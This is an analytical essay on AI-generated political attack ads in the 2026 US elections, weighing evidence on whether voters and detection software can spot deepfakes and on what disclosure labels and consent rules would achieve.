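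Republican sponsors often used AI to show an opponent with a polarising Democrat, according to the New York Times passage in Political Wire. In several cases the opponent was another Republican. During the primary in Kentucky's 4th congressional district, an ad showed Representative Thomas Massie dining, holding hands and checking into a hotel with two left-wing Democrats, Ilhan Omar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, as a "throuple". Ads on Massie's side showed his challenger, Ed Gallrein, abandoning Trump in a foxhole. In the Texas primary, an ad from Paxton's campaign showed Senator John Cornyn dancing happily with Crockett. Small text at the end said that certain video was AI "satire that does not represent real events". Cornyn's campaign showed Hunt carrying a Pomeranian as a "show dog", with no AI notice.

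The frame of Peggy Flanagan in front of a pile of cash, from the picture above Etzioni's column, uses the same technique as the Maine ad with Obama. It suggests corruption without making a claim that a fact-checker could test. The video against El-Sayed was cruder. A group called The Front Line Action used AI to generate scenes with cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11", and disclosed that it had done so.

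### Open caricature

Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-generated ads about Talarico online over several days in June. In one, he sings in an outfit like Julie Andrews' in *The Sound of Music*. Another shows him as a dishevelled street preacher with a "God is nonbinary" sign around his neck. In a third, he rolls out a mat reading "Everybody is welcome" at the border fence as tattooed men with guns cheer. The ads drew about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook, which is the number of times they appeared on a screen, not the number of people who saw them. The group did not respond to Tuquero's questions.

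Even a caricature this broad can contain a factual claim. In the song, Talarico lists "changing the gender of all your offspring" among his favourite things, but he had said that month that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. The welcome mat came from his real remark that the border should have a giant welcome mat and also "a lock on the door", but the ad left out the lock.

Some caricatures were much harder to mistake for reporting. In the Republican primary for governor of Georgia, Brad Raffensperger's ads showed his rivals shooting wildly into the air and fighting with padded poles. Burt Jones, another candidate, released an entirely AI-generated ad in which his opponent Rick Jackson shovels money into a furnace and inflates a hot-air balloon with his breath. Axios described the cartoonish videos for Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, as more like memes than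 deepfakes. According to FiftyPlusOne, fans made many of them and Pratt shared them, so those were not paid ads, and a rule about what may air would not have covered them.

### What happened in these races

The election results show no clear pattern. Massie lost his primary to Gallrein on 19 May, and Cornyn lost the Texas run-off to Paxton a week later. Jackson beat Jones in Georgia's run-off, the Wesleyan Media Project reported, while Raffensperger did not reach it. Cuomo, who had used AI to depict himself, lost to Mamdani.

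These results don't show whether AI attack ads worked, because other factors could also have affected them. In Kentucky, both sides used AI, Trump had endorsed Gallrein, and the primary drew $33 million of advertising, nearly a third of it in the final week. In Texas, Cornyn's campaign made AI ads and was also a target of them. Jackson spent more than $10 million on ads in two weeks of May, compared with a little over $4 million for Jones. Sponsors also spend more on races they expect to be close, so a target may have lost narrowly because the race was already close.

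According to EconoTimes, researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy concluded in a report that current evidence does not establish whether openly artificial political content changes election outcomes. They thought it might be more useful for raising money and rousing supporters than for changing voters' preferences. If so, vote totals would miss much of its effect. To measure the effect on votes, a sponsor could run an AI ad in some randomly chosen television markets, run a conventional version of the same attack in others, and compare the results.

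## Can voters tell when an ad is fake?

According to the headline of Etzioni's column, most voters can't spot the fakes. It isn't clear which study, if any, this claim is based on. No published experiment appears to have tested a cross-section of voters on the ads of 2026. Experiments on other videos suggest that the claim is roughly right for a lifelike clip of a person talking to the camera. It is probably too strong for political ads in general, since many show scenes that few people would think were real.

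A poll from eleven days before the column comes closest to supporting the claim. Rafferty (2026) reported the result for Scripps News, which ran the poll with Talker Research, in *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign*. Forty-three percent is less than "most", and the poll measures whether voters remember being fooled, not whether they can spot a fake, so a voter who believed a fake ad and never found out would answer no.

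*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that Etzioni co-wrote, made a similar claim, that people could no longer tell whether media was real or AI-generated. The claim relied on a 2023 study in which Joel Frank and colleagues tested about 3,000 people in the United States, Germany and China on images, sound recordings and text, but not on video.

### How researchers score detection

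In the usual experiment, people watch a mix of real and fake clips and label each one real or fake. A hit is a fake clip the viewer calls fake, and a false alarm is a real clip the viewer calls fake. Accuracy is the share of clips the viewer labels correctly.

If half the clips are fake, someone who guesses by tossing a coin will average 50 percent. A sceptic who calls every clip fake also scores 50 percent, as does a viewer who believes every clip, because each judges half the clips correctly.

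Suppose Ana and Ben each watch 50 fake clips and 50 real ones. Ana catches 30 of the fakes and wrongly doubts 10 of the real clips, so she sorts 30 + 40 = 70 correctly. Ben catches 45 fakes but doubts 25 real clips, so he also sorts 45 + 25 = 70 correctly. Despite the equal scores, Ben is more likely to doubt a real video, which helps a politician who was filmed making a gaffe.

The gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate measures skill better than the hit rate alone. The gap is 40 points for Ana (60 minus 20), 40 for Ben (90 minus 50) and zero for the sceptic.

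### What viewers achieve on recent fakes

People were not good at spotting fakes even before the current AI generators. Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers on deepfakes of all kinds and found an average accuracy of about 56 percent, with a margin of error that included 50 percent, the level of chance.

Matthew Groh and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments in which 2,215 people tried to tell real speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump from fabricated ones. People were more accurate with video and audio than with a transcript, because they relied more on how a politician spoke than on what he said. Fakes with a computer-generated voice were harder to spot than fakes with a voice actor.

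Most deepfake videos of that period altered a real recording, while many newer ones are entirely generated. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds directly in *DF26*. They estimate that 118 volunteers took part, mostly students at technical universities. Each session had 30 silent five-second clips, half of them fake, and viewers could replay a clip up to ten times.

The viewers caught 74.5 and 69.8 percent of the fakes in two collections of swapped or animated faces, but only 52.6 percent of those made by seven recent video generators. They correctly identified between 73 and 76 percent of the real clips in each collection. Because the same people judged all three collections, this is good evidence that the newer fakes are harder to spot.

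Viewers in the study by Shykula and colleagues showed a modest ability to tell fake clips from real ones. They caught 52.6 percent of the fakes and wrongly called 24 percent of the real clips fake, a gap of 29 points. Shykula and colleagues describe the 52.6 percent as near chance, but viewers who were equally suspicious and only guessing would have caught about 24 percent of the fakes. Overall accuracy works out to 64 percent.

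Results also varied a lot by generator. Viewers caught about three-quarters of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and Wan 2.6, just under half of those from Google's Veo 3.1, and only 25 percent of one set from LTX 2.3, a model that anyone can download. They called clips in that set fake about as often as real footage, so they could not tell the two apart. Viewers missed more than half of the fakes in six of the ten sets, so "most can't spot the fakes" is literally true for those sets. Each set drew only about 100 to 130 answers, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

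The LTX clips in that set started from a frame of a real video. Shykula and colleagues tested three generators, starting some clips from a real frame and others from a written description alone. Across all three generators, viewers caught 35 percent of the fakes that started from a real frame and 47 percent of those that started from a description. This matters for attack ads because a sponsor who wants the opponent to be recognisable will usually start from a photograph.

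Three other experiments used different kinds of video. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people each sorted 20 clips as real or fake, and the fakes included videos that software had altered only in part. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 participants, mostly young adults, made four judgments each. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people sorted 36 clips of historical footage, film scenes and nature, and often mistook the nature clips for AI.

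| Experiment | People | Fakes caught | Real clips recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FakeParts* | 80 | – | – | 75% |
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 195 | 72% | 79% | 76% |
| Shykula and colleagues, recent generators | about 118 | 53% | 76% | 64% |
| *Synthetic Realities* | 87 | – | – | 60% |

The later experiments have lower scores, but the clips and the people differed too much to establish a trend. The comparison within *DF26* is much stronger evidence.

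There is less evidence from recent years on audio. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found in 2025 that people identified a cloned voice as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time. When they heard a clone alongside the real speaker, they thought the two were the same person about 80 percent of the time. A voter who knows a candidate's voice well might do better, or might find a good clone more convincing.

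None of these recent experiments focused on politicians. In an experiment on an earlier generation of political deepfakes, researchers asked people outright to sort real news clips from fake ones. Those with the most political knowledge did best, but they averaged only about 60 percent correct, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

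### Confidence and skill

Polls give conflicting results on whether Americans think they can spot AI. Capital News Service (2026) reported on a September 2025 Pew Research Center study in which more than half of respondents said they were not confident they could detect AI-generated content. But Verasight, a survey company, found in 2025 that about seven in ten were confident they could recognise AI-generated videos. Part of the difference may come from the questions, since people may feel surer about video than about AI content in general.

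Neither poll tested whether people could spot deepfakes. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* sorted real and deepfake videos and rated their confidence as they went. They were almost exactly as confident about the deepfakes as about the real videos, but judged the deepfakes less accurately. This suggests voters have little reason to trust their own confidence about whether a clip is real.

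Stefanich's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports that researchers at Utah Valley University drew a harsher conclusion from a June 2026 study in which deepfakes swayed opinion as effectively as real media. Amacher, one of the presenters, told TechBuzz (2026) that people who think they are too smart to be deceived are "the perfect marks". This claim goes further than the evidence, which shows that confident people can be wrong but not that they are wrong more often than others.

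### Do older voters do worse?

After an AI ad showed Kentucky congressman Thomas Massie in a "throuple" with two Democrats, he said its makers were "hoping the older generation won’t realize it’s an AI-generated lie". Two University of Florida researchers, Natalie Ebner and Didem Pehlivanoglu, told The Washington Times (2026) that they thought he had a point. AI footage is often smoother than real footage, which makes it easier to process, and an ageing brain can mistake that ease for authenticity. People also tend to assume that what they see is real, and the researchers said this tendency grows stronger with age and repetition. They added that older people who are analytical or good with technology can still spot manipulated content.

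The same article reports that during the 2016 election, Facebook users aged 65 and over were seven times as likely to share fake news as those aged 18 to 29. But sharing an article is different from failing to spot a fake video, because people sometimes share things they doubt. Guilherme Ramos, who co-authored a study of how people share misinformation, told the newspaper that older adults share more of it because they are more partisan.

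Few studies have directly tested the effect of age. In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), a study of people with different levels of hearing, age had no significant link with accuracy among hearing participants, but older deaf and hard-of-hearing participants did worse than younger ones. The researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory, and the number of judgments implies only 31 hearing participants, too few to rule out a moderate effect of age.

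In a 2025 survey by iProov, which sells identity checks, nearly 40 percent of people aged 65 and over had never heard the term "deepfake". A high school student cites the survey in an opinion piece for The Fulcrum and also reports that young adults were the most overconfident. The first finding is weak evidence that older people are easier to fool, because someone can doubt a video without knowing the word.

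Older voters may be worse at spotting fake campaign ads, but nobody has measured this. The viewers in *DF26* were mostly students at technical universities, and they still missed nearly half of the recent fakes, so it would be a mistake to treat the problem as mainly one for older people.

### Why an ad is different from a test

Participants in these experiments know that some clips are fake, but voters watching the evening news get no such warning. In 2024, researchers at Utah Valley University made the situation more natural by not warning participants, and most said it had never crossed their minds that the content might be AI-generated (Deseret News, 2024). Voters also can't replay a television ad ten times. These differences probably lead the experiments to overstate how many fakes people catch.

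Other differences help the voter. Most speakers in the *DF26* clips were strangers in ordinary settings, and the researchers removed clips with captions or other text. An attack ad has a hostile narrator and a named sponsor, and it may show something as unlikely as Massie's "throuple", which a viewer can doubt without finding a flaw in the picture. News coverage also helps voters who see it. Partisanship can help or hurt, since the target's supporters have a reason to doubt the ad and opponents have a reason to believe it.

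These clues are much weaker for an ad that shows a candidate calmly reading a statement, like the Republican committee's deepfake of James Talarico. Even a viewer who realises that the footage in Ken Paxton's "King James" ad is artificial might not know which of the lines Talarico really said.

Voters could catch more fakes by becoming more suspicious, but they would also reject more genuine footage. That would increase the liar's dividend. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, Walker (2026) reports that Nate Persily, co-director of the Stanford Law AI Initiative, described this dividend as a greater danger than people being duped. Sarah Kreps of Cornell said in the same article that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume content is fake until proven otherwise. Voters who did that would be like the sceptic who scores 50 percent.

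### Can software do it for them?

Etzioni's nonprofit, TrueMedia.org, produced one of the best-known tests of detection software. Chandra and colleagues collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024, mainly through social media and the nonprofit's website. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. Because it consists of suspected fakes, it is harder to judge than a random sample of online media.

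The researchers scored detectors mainly by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Nine freely available detectors had scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on older academic collections, but scored between 0.43 and 0.63 on the new one. Chandra and colleagues reported average falls of 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images, though the scores in their table work out to about 41 percent for video.

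Commercial detectors did better, and the best correctly classified 78 percent of videos, 89 percent of audio recordings and 82 percent of images. The audio score is inflated because the researchers had used commercial detectors to help decide which recordings were fake when they could not trace the source.

The researchers estimated that trained human analysts would be at least 90 percent accurate, because their own labellers disagreed on fewer than one item in ten. This estimate is rough, since two labellers can agree and both be wrong. The labellers also had an advantage over software and voters because they could search for the original recording and read fact-checks.

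Etzioni told UW CoMotion, a University of Washington office, that TrueMedia.org's tool was consistently over 90 percent accurate. No commercial detector in the benchmark reached that level. Both statements can be true if the tool gained accuracy by combining several detectors, or if the benchmark's material was harder than what the tool usually received. Etzioni also told Marketplace that a detector that is always right is "virtually impossible", because the generators keep improving and noise or low resolution can hide the evidence.

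A typical attack ad has music and captions, and many switch between genuine and generated footage. These features make fakes harder for software to detect. In the 2024 benchmark, background music reduced the accuracy of audio detectors by about 18 percent, even after the researchers had retrained them on similar material. Text on an image reduced accuracy by 9 percent, and mixing real and fake faces in a video reduced it by 31 percent.

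In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from real political incidents. The best academic or government detector reached an AUC of only 0.75 for images and 0.74 for videos. Paid tools generally did better but also struggled, especially with video. Carefully adjusting a detector's threshold, the score above which it classifies something as fake, improved the results, but the researchers thought this needed more expertise than an average user has.

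Retraining can improve detectors a great deal. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) reworked a simple free detector and raised its accuracy on TrueMedia.org's images from 63 to 81 percent, close to the best commercial result. Shykula and colleagues found that retraining can also help with video, but unpredictably. Nine detectors trained on a 2019 collection scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on the team's recent fakes. After the team retrained one on videos from a single new generator, it scored at least 0.93 on three of the four commercial generators. Retraining it on a different generator's videos brought almost no average gain, and a third choice of training videos made it worse.

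Software sometimes detects fakes that people cannot. Three of those detectors scored about 0.8 on the LTX clips that viewers could not tell from real footage. But the viewers in *FakeParts* beat every automated method tested. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), researchers picked out 633 generated videos that all five reviewers had taken for real and found that they were difficult for detectors too. Circulation on social media weakened detection further, a problem that an ad sent directly from its sponsor to a station would avoid.

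A station that screened every ad would also get many false alarms, because most ads are genuine. Suppose it checks 1,000 political ads, 40 of which contain deepfakes, with a detector that correctly identifies 78 percent of deepfakes and 78 percent of genuine ads. The detector would catch 31 deepfakes, miss nine, and wrongly flag 211 genuine ads. Someone would have to check all 242 flagged ads before the station could fairly refuse any of them.

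## Does a label change what viewers believe?

Etzioni's rule relies on sponsors to disclose fake footage, which neither viewers nor software can reliably detect. A label could change whether viewers know the footage is fake and what they think of the person shown and the sponsor, but only if they notice it. Experiments suggest that many viewers miss a small label, that most people who get a clear warning believe it, and that the fake still does some damage to its target.

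### Noticing the label

In 2024 Scott Brennen and his team at New York University's Center on Technology Policy tested two labels, one required by Michigan law and the other by Florida law. They showed people online ads for invented candidates in county commission races, with one of the labels or none. About 1,000 people took part, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Brennen said in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that the labels had small effects, partly because many viewers didn't notice them.

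The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants had similar results with a mock mayoral ad, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Many viewers missed the label in small type, while larger type measurably reduced their trust. This gives sponsors a reason to make required labels small.

How long a label stays on screen also matters. MediaScience, an advertising research company, tried four labels on commercial video ads with 900 American respondents. A text label in the first three seconds raised awareness of the AI by 28 percent, and one that ran throughout the ad raised it by 36 percent, according to TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*. An icon did worst, although 42 percent of respondents preferred it.

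### Knowing the footage is fake

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of label wording, which used pictures rather than video. In two experiments in late 2023, 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image, with or without a label in a small banner underneath. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed the post's main claims.

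Every label lowered belief, but not by much. The researchers measured the change in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27. If answers follow a bell curve, the first label would move someone from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile, and the second to about its 39th. In the second experiment, a label that combined the AI notice with a warning that the image "could mislead people" lowered belief by 0.34.

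The "AI-Generated" label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share the post. In the first experiment, the three labels that did not mention AI all made people less likely to say they would share it. These effects on sharing matter for ads that spread largely without paid airtime, like Ken Paxton's "King James".

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested a much blunter warning for videos in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. Before some participants watched a deepfake, they were told that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Across three experiments, 60 to 82 percent of these viewers then said it was a deepfake. Most who said so cited something in the video itself, such as a visual flaw, and only a minority mentioned the warning. People apparently want to check for themselves, which will become harder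 as the flaws disappear.

The warning in those experiments appeared to come from a social media platform, and some viewers may not have trusted it. A sponsor's label on its own attack ad might be more believable, because the sponsor is admitting something that weakens its case.

### What viewers think of the person shown

Clark and Lewandowsky mainly asked whether people can disregard a video they know is fake. In the first two experiments, Americans watched a minute of secretly filmed footage in which John Carter, a fictional local official, admits taking a bribe. Some saw a version with an actor playing Carter, and others saw a deepfake with a different actor's face. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covers the confession. The third experiment, in Britain, used a fictional vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat.

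Participants rated guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes) and explained their answers. The table shows the mean rating in the second experiment and the share of viewers in the second and third experiments who judged the person guilty because of what they saw in the video.

| Video and warning | Mean guilt, official | Guilty because of video, official | Guilty because of video, influencer |
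|---|---|---|---|
| Fake, no warning | 2.14 | 87% | 88% |
| Fake, warned that deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 63% | – |
| Fake, warned that this is a deepfake | 0.62 | 47% | 56% |
| Real, no warning | 2.18 | 90% | 83% |
| Real, warned that deepfakes exist | 1.49 | 82% | – |
| Real, warned that this is a deepfake | 1.29 | 66% | 79% |
| Confession inaudible | −0.29 | 10% | – |

The deepfake of the official raised his guilt rating over the control by 2.43 points when viewers got no warning and by 0.91 points when they got the specific warning. The warning therefore removed a little over 60 percent of the effect, but each group had only 34 to 48 people, so the true figure could be quite different.

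In each experiment, about half of the viewers who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to judge the person guilty. In the first experiment, viewers who received the warning and watched the deepfake also rated Carter about one standard deviation less suitable for public office than the control group did.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the fictional setting may have caused some of this. Someone who watches a fake confession by an invented man may treat it as a clue about the story because they have no other information. Voters usually know more about a candidate, which should make a fake less influential. But the participants also read the warning on its own before the video started, whereas viewers of an ad have to read the label while watching the picture and listening to the narrator.

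Other experiments on political deepfakes have had similar results. A study in *Communication Research* found that deepfakes reduced support for politicians even when viewers suspected a fake, and that fact-checks did not fully repair the damage (Petrova, 2026, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*). This supports Etzioni's view that a fake can do harm without fooling anyone.

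Explaining the deception to viewers may work better than a label. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), researchers showed 443 people made-up political scandals as deepfake videos, synthetic audio or text. The deepfakes planted false memories and in some cases cut people's stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20 percent, though they were not consistently more effective than text. In a follow-up with 300 people, the researchers explained the deception afterwards and found no lasting change in beliefs or memories. A 30-second ad has no room for such an explanation. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* tested a fake video of a witness accusing someone of a crime, and its results suggest that attacking the speaker's credibility is no substitute.

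Labels may have even less effect when an ad makes an argument. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written case for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an AI model had written it, some were led to think a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. Nearly 95 percent of those who saw the AI label believed it. The messages raised support by 9.7 points out of 100 on average, and the AI label changed that by only 0.1 points compared with no label. The margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about 1.7 points, which is less than a fifth of the total effect.

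This result applies only loosely to deepfakes. The strength of an argument for paying athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it, but a video of a bribe is evidence only if the bribe happened. The result is more relevant to ads like the Republican committee's, where the AI-generated speech consists of words the target really wrote.

### What viewers think of the sponsor

Brennen's team found that, without a label, viewers of an attack ad rated the attacker and the target about equally for trustworthiness and appeal. A label significantly lowered the attacker's rating but left the target's unchanged. Brennen told Marketplace that his team had not predicted this.

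The penalty came from viewers in the candidate's own party, and from viewers of candidates with no clear party. People already rated the other party's candidates so low that a label could hardly lower their ratings much further. The penalty might still worry a campaign, because political ads seldom change how people vote but can help with turnout and fundraising, both of which depend on a candidate's own side.

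The consultants' study tracked viewers' moment-by-moment reactions to two versions of the mayoral ad. Both used the same script, but one was made without AI and the other gave the candidate an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. Approval of the message "declined sharply" as soon as the label appeared, and viewers paid closer attention to the ad. The label lowered trust even in the version made without AI, so the label itself must have caused at least part of the loss. Political consultants have an interest in showing that disclosure rules are harmful, but their result broadly agrees with Brennen's.

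MediaScience found no such penalty. None of the four labels it tested significantly reduced viewers' liking for an ad, their memory of it or their attitude to the brand, according to EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn’t the problem for most consumers*. MediaScience has an interest in the result, since it developed an AI video platform that was included in the study. Both findings may be right. Someone watching a shampoo commercial has little reason to care whether the bathroom is real, but a voter may see an AI label on a political ad as a sign of dishonesty.

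### Words, size, duration and sound

The Republican committee's deepfake of James Talarico was accurately labeled "AI GENERATED", but the label gave viewers very little information. The news site The Slop called the text faint and small. The label is circled in the picture above Etzioni's column, which suggests that readers would otherwise overlook it.

Making the label bigger would solve only part of the problem, because a viewer who sees "AI GENERATED" could still wrongly dismiss the genuine posts or believe the invented asides. The first mistake is a real risk. In two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, labeling headlines as AI-generated made them seem less accurate, whether they were true or false (Altay and Gilardi, 2024, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*).

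People most often associate stronger words such as "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI made it, according to research that MIT Sloan described. "Manipulated" might therefore lead viewers to reject the posts as well. Michigan's label is clearer about what matters, warning that a video "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur", but it doesn't mention AI. Brennen's participants tended to assume that ordinary video editing was responsible.

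A plain label for the Talarico ad might say, "AI made this video. Talarico wrote the posts but not the comments about them." For the ad in which Mike Mazzei hugs Hillary Clinton, "This hug never happened" would be enough. With either label, viewers would not have to work out what "AI-generated" implies about the facts. None of the experiments described here tested a label about consent, such as "Talarico did not agree to this", so its effect is unknown. It could also mislead, since politicians seldom agree to the use of genuine footage in attack ads either.

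The label should be readable on a phone and stay on screen for as long as the fake person does. Keeping it on screen need not make the ad less memorable. In MediaScience's test, ads with a label throughout scored 49 for memory, compared with 46 for ads with a three-second label and 36 for ads with no label. However, the First Amendment may limit how much of an ad a compulsory label can occupy.

A bill that Representative Shontel Brown proposed in October 2026 would let sponsors use an "AI" mark modelled on the copyright sign instead of a written disclaimer, according to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026). The mark would take up less room, but MediaScience's poor result for its icon is a reason to prefer words, at least until people learn what the mark means.

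A spoken notice could reach people who are not looking at the screen. It would not be a new idea, since candidates already speak a line approving their own ads. The evidence for it is thin. In *Now you see me*, an eye-tracking study of product placement in music videos, a brand's melody drew attention to a notice only when the notice also had text and a picture. Many people watch online video with the sound off, so speech should accompany the written label rather than replace it. A five-second sentence would also take up a sixth of a 30-second ad.

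### What viewers infer from a missing label

Once some fakes carry labels, viewers may trust the rest more, which is the implied-truth effect. Some of that extra trust is justified. Suppose a share *p* of ads is fake, sponsors label a share *c* of the fakes, and nobody labels a genuine ad. The unlabelled fakes then make up *p*(1 − *c*) of all ads, and all unlabelled ads together make up 1 − *pc*. The chance that an unlabelled ad is fake is therefore

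*p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*).

If 200 of 1,000 ads are fake and none are labelled, a viewer should give each ad a 20 percent chance of being fake. If sponsors label a quarter of the fakes, 150 fakes remain among 950 unlabelled ads, so the chance that an unlabelled ad is fake falls to 15.8 percent. If they label 90 percent of the fakes, 20 remain among 820 unlabelled ads, and the chance falls to 2.4 percent.

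When compliance is low, a missing label is almost no evidence that an ad is real, and a viewer who takes it as proof will be wrong about nearly one unlabelled ad in six. This is close to the situation in October 2026, when about 27 percent of known AI political ads had an AI label. When compliance is high, the error rate falls to one in 41. But the few sponsors who still break the rule would gain more from each fake, because viewers would have more reason to trust it.

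Whether labels reduce belief in fakes overall depends on the size of the two effects and on the compliance rate, *c*. If a label lowers belief in a fake by *a*, and the lack of one raises belief in an unlabelled fake by *b*, then labels reduce average belief in fakes when *ca* is greater than (1 − *c*)*b*. At 25 percent compliance, *b* must be less than a third of *a*. At 90 percent, labels would still help if *b* were almost nine times as large as *a*.

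Nobody has good measurements of *b* for political video. Wittenberg and colleagues raised the problem and cited earlier research on both sides, but could not test it because each participant saw only one post. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also examines partial labelling and the risk that labels reduce belief in true information accompanied by an AI-made picture.

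One remedy is to label genuine content too, as *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) proposes. Talarico did this voluntarily with his "Made by humans, not AI" video. But a dishonest sponsor could put the same words on a deepfake, so somebody would have to check such labels. More labels could also lead people to ignore them all, a problem the online advertising trade body IAB (2026) calls "label fatigue".

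A consent rule would produce fewer labels than a technology rule, which should limit label fatigue. But it would also make a missing label harder to interpret. An ad could show a candidate in front of an AI-generated factory without a label, since she agreed to her own depiction, and viewers who took the missing label to mean "no AI" would be wrong.

### Genuine footage that politicians call fake

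The liar's dividend depends on people believing a politician who dismisses real evidence. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this in *The Liar's Dividend*, using survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. When a true report of a scandal was in text, politicians who called it misinformation kept more support than those who did not. The tactic did not work against video. The researchers collected their data before convincing AI video was widely available, so voters might find the excuse more plausible now.

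Clark and Lewandowsky wrongly told some viewers that a real video was a deepfake. The share who judged the official guilty because of the video fell from 90 to 66 percent. For the influencer, the share fell only from 83 to 79 percent, and the change in her average guilt rating was not statistically significant. A false warning can therefore protect a guilty person, but it does not do so reliably.

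Their general warning, which told people only that deepfakes exist, is more concerning. It didn't make viewers of either version of the official's video more likely to call it a deepfake, yet it lowered his guilt rating even when the confession was real. General warnings don't seem to make people good at detection either. Hedrih (2024), in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, describes a British experiment that tested prior warnings, in which only 21.6 percent of participants picked the one deepfake out of five videos, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

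If a station ran a notice before every commercial break saying "some political ads use AI", it would probably help politicians who were caught on camera claim that the real footage was fake. A label on a particular fake is safer, since sponsors have little reason to label their own genuine footage. If nearly all sponsors complied, few unlabelled videos would be fake, so the claim would also become less plausible.

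### Could labels deter sponsors?

A label could be useful even if viewers learned nothing from it. If sponsors lost support because of it, some would stop making fakes or switch to genuine footage. Kathy Hochul's opponents could still attack her record without faking a walk with Zohran Mamdani. A label would also give the target and reporters an admission to quote, so they would not need detection software to prove the ad was faked.

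Brennen's results are the best evidence that labels hurt the advertiser, because they concern attack ads and the penalty fell on the attacker. Engadget also reported that participants were more willing to flag labeled ads. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* gives some support from commercial research, in which AI disclosures reduced the share of people who clicked on ads by 2.23 percentage points, apparently because people thought the advertiser had made little effort. Many online ads get fewer than two clicks per hundred views, so these ads must have started from an unusually high rate, and the figure can't be used to estimate what a campaign would lose. MediaScience's study is evidence against any general penalty.

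Labels would probably be a weaker deterrent for the sponsors who made many of the best-known fakes of 2026. Brennen tested ads by candidates, who need viewers to like them. Citizens for Sanity, one of these sponsors, is not on any ballot, and few voters know who runs it. A label would deter it only if viewers blamed the candidate it was helping or if its donors objected.

State laws offer a rough test of deterrence. Gueorguieva and colleagues used software to look for AI-generated text and images from 12,977 candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025. They compared candidates in each state before and after it passed a law on AI in elections, adjusting for changes elsewhere in the same years. Overall, the laws had no measurable effect on how much AI content candidates produced. Federal candidates used slightly less under such laws, but the researchers caution that the laws may not be the reason.

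This is weak evidence that the laws don't deter deceptive content. Most of the laws cover only that kind of content, but the study counted all AI content, so a law could stop every deepfake and hardly change the total. The data also end before the 2026 surge in AI political ads.

Gueorguieva and colleagues also checked 505 posts on X with images that their software had flagged as made with AI, and found no disclosure on any of them. The software may have flagged many ordinary photographs, so the missing disclosures don't necessarily show that candidates leave AI images unlabeled. When the researchers tested it on 340 images, half of them made with AI, it wrongly flagged about one in ten of those made without AI. It flagged only 6.1 percent of the campaign images, so a one-in-ten error rate could account for every image it flagged.

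The sponsors' choices are a better sign that they expect labels to make their ads less persuasive. By September 2026, they had on average spent much more on an AI ad without an AI label than on one with a label. They may have had other reasons, such as which states the expensive races were in. But the Republican committee had no obvious reason to shrink and fade the label on its Talarico ad unless it thought viewers who read the label would be harder to persuade.

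## Which ads would a consent rule cover?

A label can inform viewers only if the ad must carry one, and rules based on technology, deception or consent would require labels on different ads.

The argument for a technology rule is that viewers are entitled to know how a sponsor made a political ad. In Public Citizen's *New FCC AI Disclosure Rule Is a Desperately Needed Safeguard for Elections*, the advocacy group's co-president, Robert Weissman, welcomed a proposal by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and said that "consumers have a right to know when AI tools are being used". Under the proposal's suggested wording, a station would announce that an ad "contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence", according to the law firm Pillsbury, and nobody would have to decide whether the ad was misleading.

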